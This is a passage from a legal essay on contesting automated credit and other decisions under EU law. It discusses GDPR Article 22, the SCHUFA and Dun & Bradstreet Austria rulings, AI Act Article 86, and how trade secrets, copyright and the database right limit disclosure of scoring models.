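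The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a consumer, and a lender had then refused the consumer credit. The agency maintained that the lender had made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, they warned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk a gap in legal protection. They also confirmed the data protection authorities' reading of Article 22(1) as a prohibition, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

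After this ruling, the translator could contest the 14% with the scoring company even if a bank employee signed every refusal. The ruling would help her less against the 12% limit, which the company did not set. She would also have to show that the bank relied heavily on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the Court left that question of fact to the German court, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. If the employee often departed from the score, Article 22 would still not cover the decision.

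Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, covers some decisions in which a human plays a real part. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which grants a right to contest but doesn't mention explanation, Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision. By Bayamlıoğlu's reasoning, an explanation alone protects her less than a right to contest would.

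The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Lawmakers have since reworked the timetable for high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, on 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on fixed dates for a related duty in Article 26(11), to tell people that such a system is in use. This duty matters because people who don't know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

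Legislation offers another way around the safeguards, since Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorises. Bayamlıoğlu warned that some member states had turned this into a near-blanket exemption for public bodies, while France gave people access to an algorithm's rules and source code. He proposed that the EU's data protection authorities act promptly to stop the right from varying so much between countries. The SCHUFA judgment also limits national legislators. According to Thomas Helbing's summary, an authorising law must not settle in advance how to balance the interests of the company and the individual. The Court left it to judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring was valid.

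The exception for contracts matters most to businesses, and it is the one the Commission has tried to widen. Bayamlıoğlu reads it narrowly, so that automation is not "necessary" for a contract just because it makes the company more efficient. In its "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Commission proposed that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the translator's bank, which could pay people to read loan applications, but she would keep her right to contest the result. Supporters regard the change as a clarification, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

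The member states appear to have resisted the change. A compromise draft that circulated in the Council in early 2026 seems to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not list Article 22 among the amendments. Negotiations with Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the data protection and privacy parts. The package was still under discussion on 23 November, and Article 22 still has its 2016 wording. That day, the responsible commissioner insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation", Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

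### What makes a decision wrong

Article 22 contains no standard for deciding whether the translator is right, even if she gets a hearing. Bayamlıoğlu treats the article as purely procedural and expects the standards to come from the law of each field, such as labour, insurance or consumer law. He prefers this because fairness and equality depend on context, and he worries that expressing them as statistics would mislead policymakers into thinking that software can easily guarantee them.

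His answer works where another law sets a definite rule. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to judge applicants on relevant and accurate financial information and bars them from using social networks as a source. A borrower whose screen name had counted against her could therefore point to a rule the lender had broken. The directive is of little use against the 12% limit, because it does not specify how much risk banks should accept. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination is in a stronger position. EU equality law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or age. Once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

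## Trade secrets, intellectual property and the limits of disclosure

The right to contest is of little use to the translator if the bank can call its model confidential whenever she asks about it. In his 2022 article, Bayamlıoğlu treats secrecy as an obstacle separate from complexity. Companies have two main reasons for secrecy, which they tend to conflate. They want to stop applicants from gaming the system and rival firms from copying it.

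### Applicants who game the system

People game a decision system when they change what it registers to get a better result. Bayamlıoğlu considers this rational if it costs less than the person expects to gain. Suppose the translator thinks a trick would raise her chance of getting the loan by 30 percentage points, and the loan is worth €400 to her. She gains on average if the trick costs less than 0.3 × €400, or €120.

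Bayamlıoğlu takes his main example from the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. A loan applicant can improve her credit score by paying her bills on time. She can also try to discover the lender's proxies, the measurable features that stand in for creditworthiness, and manipulate those. The lender wants her to pay her bills on time, so it has little reason to hide that this counts. Manipulating a proxy improves her score without reducing the risk that she will default.

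The two are not always easy to tell apart. If the translator learns that the model measures how much her monthly deposits vary, she could collect her fees in a second account and pay herself the same amount every month. Her income would be as uncertain as before. But she would need savings to keep up the payments when she had little work, and savings make her a safer borrower.

Controllers have a good case for secrecy when a feature is easy to fake. If thousands of freelancers smoothed their deposits, the feature would stop predicting anything, and the bank might charge all freelancers more to cover its losses. If an insurer announced that it inspects every claim above €2,000, it could expect many claims just below that amount. Bayamlıoğlu accepts that companies can defend the accuracy of their systems under their right to conduct a business, and that gaming is often a civil wrong or a breach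 of contract. But he doesn't accept a general rule of secrecy. Following the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, he argues that gaming takes several forms, some of them harmless or even desirable, and that no single justification covers them all.

The technical defences against gaming also hurt honest applicants. Companies make their models more complex, change the parameters often or draw their proxies from different sources, which makes a refusal harder to understand. Bayamlıoğlu adds that systems are harder to game when they rely on characteristics people can't change or on behaviour they don't control. A person rejected on such grounds has no obvious way to improve their next application.

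### Competitors who copy it

A credit-scoring company may spend years finding out which features predict default. A rival that obtained the results could offer the same product without doing that research. Anyone, including the rival's employees, can apply for a loan and then ask how the lender scored them.

Even modest disclosures can add up. Suppose the bank uses a simple model with 15 features, in which the risk of default *p* depends on the applicant's data *x* and on fixed weights *w*:

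log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₅*x*₁₅

The model has 16 unknown weights. If the bank tells applicants their exact risk and the exact data it used, 16 applicants with sufficiently different data can pool this information and solve for all the weights, even though the bank never disclosed its formula. Complex models are harder to reconstruct, but the bank can reasonably argue that it can't judge each disclosure in isolation.

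Bayamlıoğlu observes that companies keep such information to themselves mostly through physical control of their systems, sometimes backed by contracts that forbid testing or reverse engineering. The publishers in his 2007 thesis used software in much the same way. The law becomes important when someone demands access and the company needs a ground for refusing.

### Copyright, the database right and trade secrets

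Bayamlıoğlu (2023), in *Machine learning and the relevance of IP rights*, examined those grounds. The article appeared in the *European Review of Private Law* and has three questions:

- How far can a controller rely on intellectual property to excuse itself from making transparent and contestable decisions, for example under Article 22 of the GDPR?
- Which exceptions and limitations in intellectual property law count against such an excuse?
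- What solutions are available, either within intellectual property law or through regulation?

Intellectual property questions arise because Bayamlıoğlu takes transparency to include audits and outside testing as well as disclosure. An auditor may have to copy or modify a model, its software or its training data to see how they behave. He argues that this inevitably involves reproduction or adaptation, which intellectual property law often reserves to the owner.

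He had already argued in his 2022 article that, of trade secret law, copyright and the EU's database right, only trade secret law can fully justify keeping information from someone. Copyright and the database right restrict what people do with protected material, such as copying or adapting it, but don't make its contents secret. The bank therefore can't cite copyright to justify not telling the translator that her irregular deposits counted against her, though the scoring company might cite it against an auditor who wants to copy the software.

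EU copyright law protects the way a programmer has written a program, but not the ideas and principles behind it. A plain description of how the software weighs income doesn't reproduce any code. It is less clear whether copyright covers the weights a model has learned, since no person wrote them. The 2009 Computer Programs Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program functions, and invalidates contract terms that forbid this. The bank could therefore test the software even if the scoring company's licence forbade it. The translator couldn't, because she has no right to use the program. Another exception allows users to turn a finished program back into readable code, known as decompilation, but its purpose is to make programs work together, so it doesn't help much in checking for fairness.

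The database right in the 1996 Database Directive lets someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting data prevent others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the database for 15 years. Training data are the most likely to be protected, but not all of them will qualify. The Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent on creating data doesn't count as investment in obtaining them, so a bank may have no such right in the records its own lending produces. In any case, the right wouldn't stop the translator from seeing her own file, which is far too small a part of the database. It could be an obstacle for an auditor who needed the whole database. Member states may allow extraction for administrative or judicial proceedings, but that would help a data protection authority more than an auditor hired by a consumer group.

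Trade secret law is the serious obstacle to disclosure. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it isn't generally known or readily accessible in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Every lender knows that missed payments predict default, so a bank can't claim this as its secret, but the exact weight it gives missed payments might qualify. *Transparent AI?*, a 2023 article on disclosure under the AI Act, likewise argues that some technical details of AI systems are not trade secrets, and that exceptions apply to those that are.

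The most relevant exception makes it lawful to acquire or disclose a trade secret where EU or national law requires or allows it. This exception can't settle the translator's case, because she and the bank disagree about what the GDPR requires. The directive's recitals give her some support, since they state that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their personal data.

The exceptions for copying protect only someone who already has access, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let an auditor in. Lawmakers could write an explicit exception for audits into copyright law, but a regulator or court might still have to order the company to open its system. This is a reason to pursue both routes in Bayamlıoğlu's third question.

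One form of access is inspection by a designated body, which he had proposed in 2022. Because the body keeps the sensitive details confidential, he called this "selective transparency", a term he took from Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll. EU lawmakers have since used a similar approach in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, as Margoni and King (2026) describe them, developers give sensitive information in confidence to narrower audiences and publish a summary of the training content. The summary is meant to help parties such as copyright holders enforce their rights, so it would be of little use to a rejected loan applicant.

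Bayamlıoğlu completed his Tilburg thesis, subtitled "Impediments and affordances under EU Law", three months before his 2022 article appeared. He uses the same two terms in the article, where the impediments are technical complexity and business secrecy, and the affordances are the legal and technical means of making a decision contestable despite them. He ends the article by calling for research to separate genuine legal barriers from claims that companies use as a pretext for secrecy.

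### Recital 63

The GDPR addresses the conflict most directly in Recital 63, which concerns the right of access. Under the recital, access should not harm other people's rights, such as those in trade secrets, intellectual property and software copyright, but protecting these interests should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require of explanations under the GDPR, reads the recital as giving controllers some protection. Bayamlıoğlu gives it less weight. He notes that it appears in connection with remote access to personal data, though he sees no objection to applying it to Article 22. In his view it restates what would be true without it, because EU law has to respect property as a fundamental right. He also cites the EU's data protection authorities, who told businesses in 2018 that they can't use trade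 secrets to deny access categorically and should weigh the interests case by case.

He was probably right about the recital, but controllers can also rely on a binding provision, Article 15(4) of the GDPR, under which the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Neither text specifies who should weigh the competing rights. If the controller does, it is deciding a dispute to which it is a party.

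### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to the judgment, a mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more. It particularly wanted to withhold its calculation logic and exact data sources, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this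 wasn't enough, and its decision became final.

CK still got nothing more. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done its duty, although it had supplied no new information since the ruling. She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert's list included:

- her personal data that went into each factor;
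- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check the answers, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit with a refusal over €10 a month.

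The CJEU required a fuller explanation than the expert had proposed, with less mathematics. A controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one the company had shown her, the company also had to explain the difference.

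A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because a member state can't fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic reason to refuse disclosure should be revised. The ruling left CK's dispute to the court in Vienna, but according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

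### Bayamlıoğlu's claims after the ruling

The CJEU held that people are entitled to information about automated decisions under Article 15 mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest. This supports Bayamlıoğlu's 2022 argument that the information rights are effective only if they serve those rights. The ruling also confirms his view that trade secrets call for a case-by-case assessment, and it gives authorities and courts a role close to the one they would have under selective transparency.

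The judgment fits less well with Bayamlıoğlu's comparison of the duty to inform to an obligation of conduct, for which reasonable effort is enough. The judges held that complexity doesn't relieve a controller of its duty to explain, so the duty to inform is stricter than he supposed. They also based a right to explanation on Article 15. Bayamlıoğlu had called the dispute over that right mostly irrelevant, but the right is quite useful to someone in CK's position. The judges did not say what should happen if nobody can explain a model concisely. Bayamlıoğlu's answer, that the controller must find another way to make the decision contestable or stop automating it, remains untested.

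The case was about access to information, so the judgment also does not address most of what the 2023 article covers. The judges mentioned software copyright only when they restated Recital 63 and their earlier case law on it. They did not consider whether an auditor may copy a model or extract its training data, or decide whether Dun & Bradstreet's method was a trade secret. In *Transparency of algorithmic decision-making*, Kokoulina (2023) had expected the Court to offer some guidance on Article 22, but warned that the difficulty of defining the scope of trade secrecy extends well beyond automated decisions.

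The judges also didn't address gaming, although the explanation they suggested could make it easier. If the bank tells the translator that it would have approved her had her deposits varied by less than 25%, she knows exactly what to fake. Controllers will presumably raise this concern when authorities and courts weigh the competing interests, and they can cite their freedom to conduct a business. The judges didn't indicate how much that concern should count against an applicant's need to understand a refusal.

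The person affected may also find it hard to take part in the weighing. The Vienna court had asked what rights CK should have if only an authority or court saw the protected information, and the CJEU gave no separate answer. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the 2016 directive requires that at least one person from each side and their lawyers have access to the confidential documents. A similar rule would let the translator's lawyer examine the bank's model under a duty of secrecy and make arguments about it. Without such a rule, the translator has to rely on an official to notice what is wrong with her score, which no one has explained to her.
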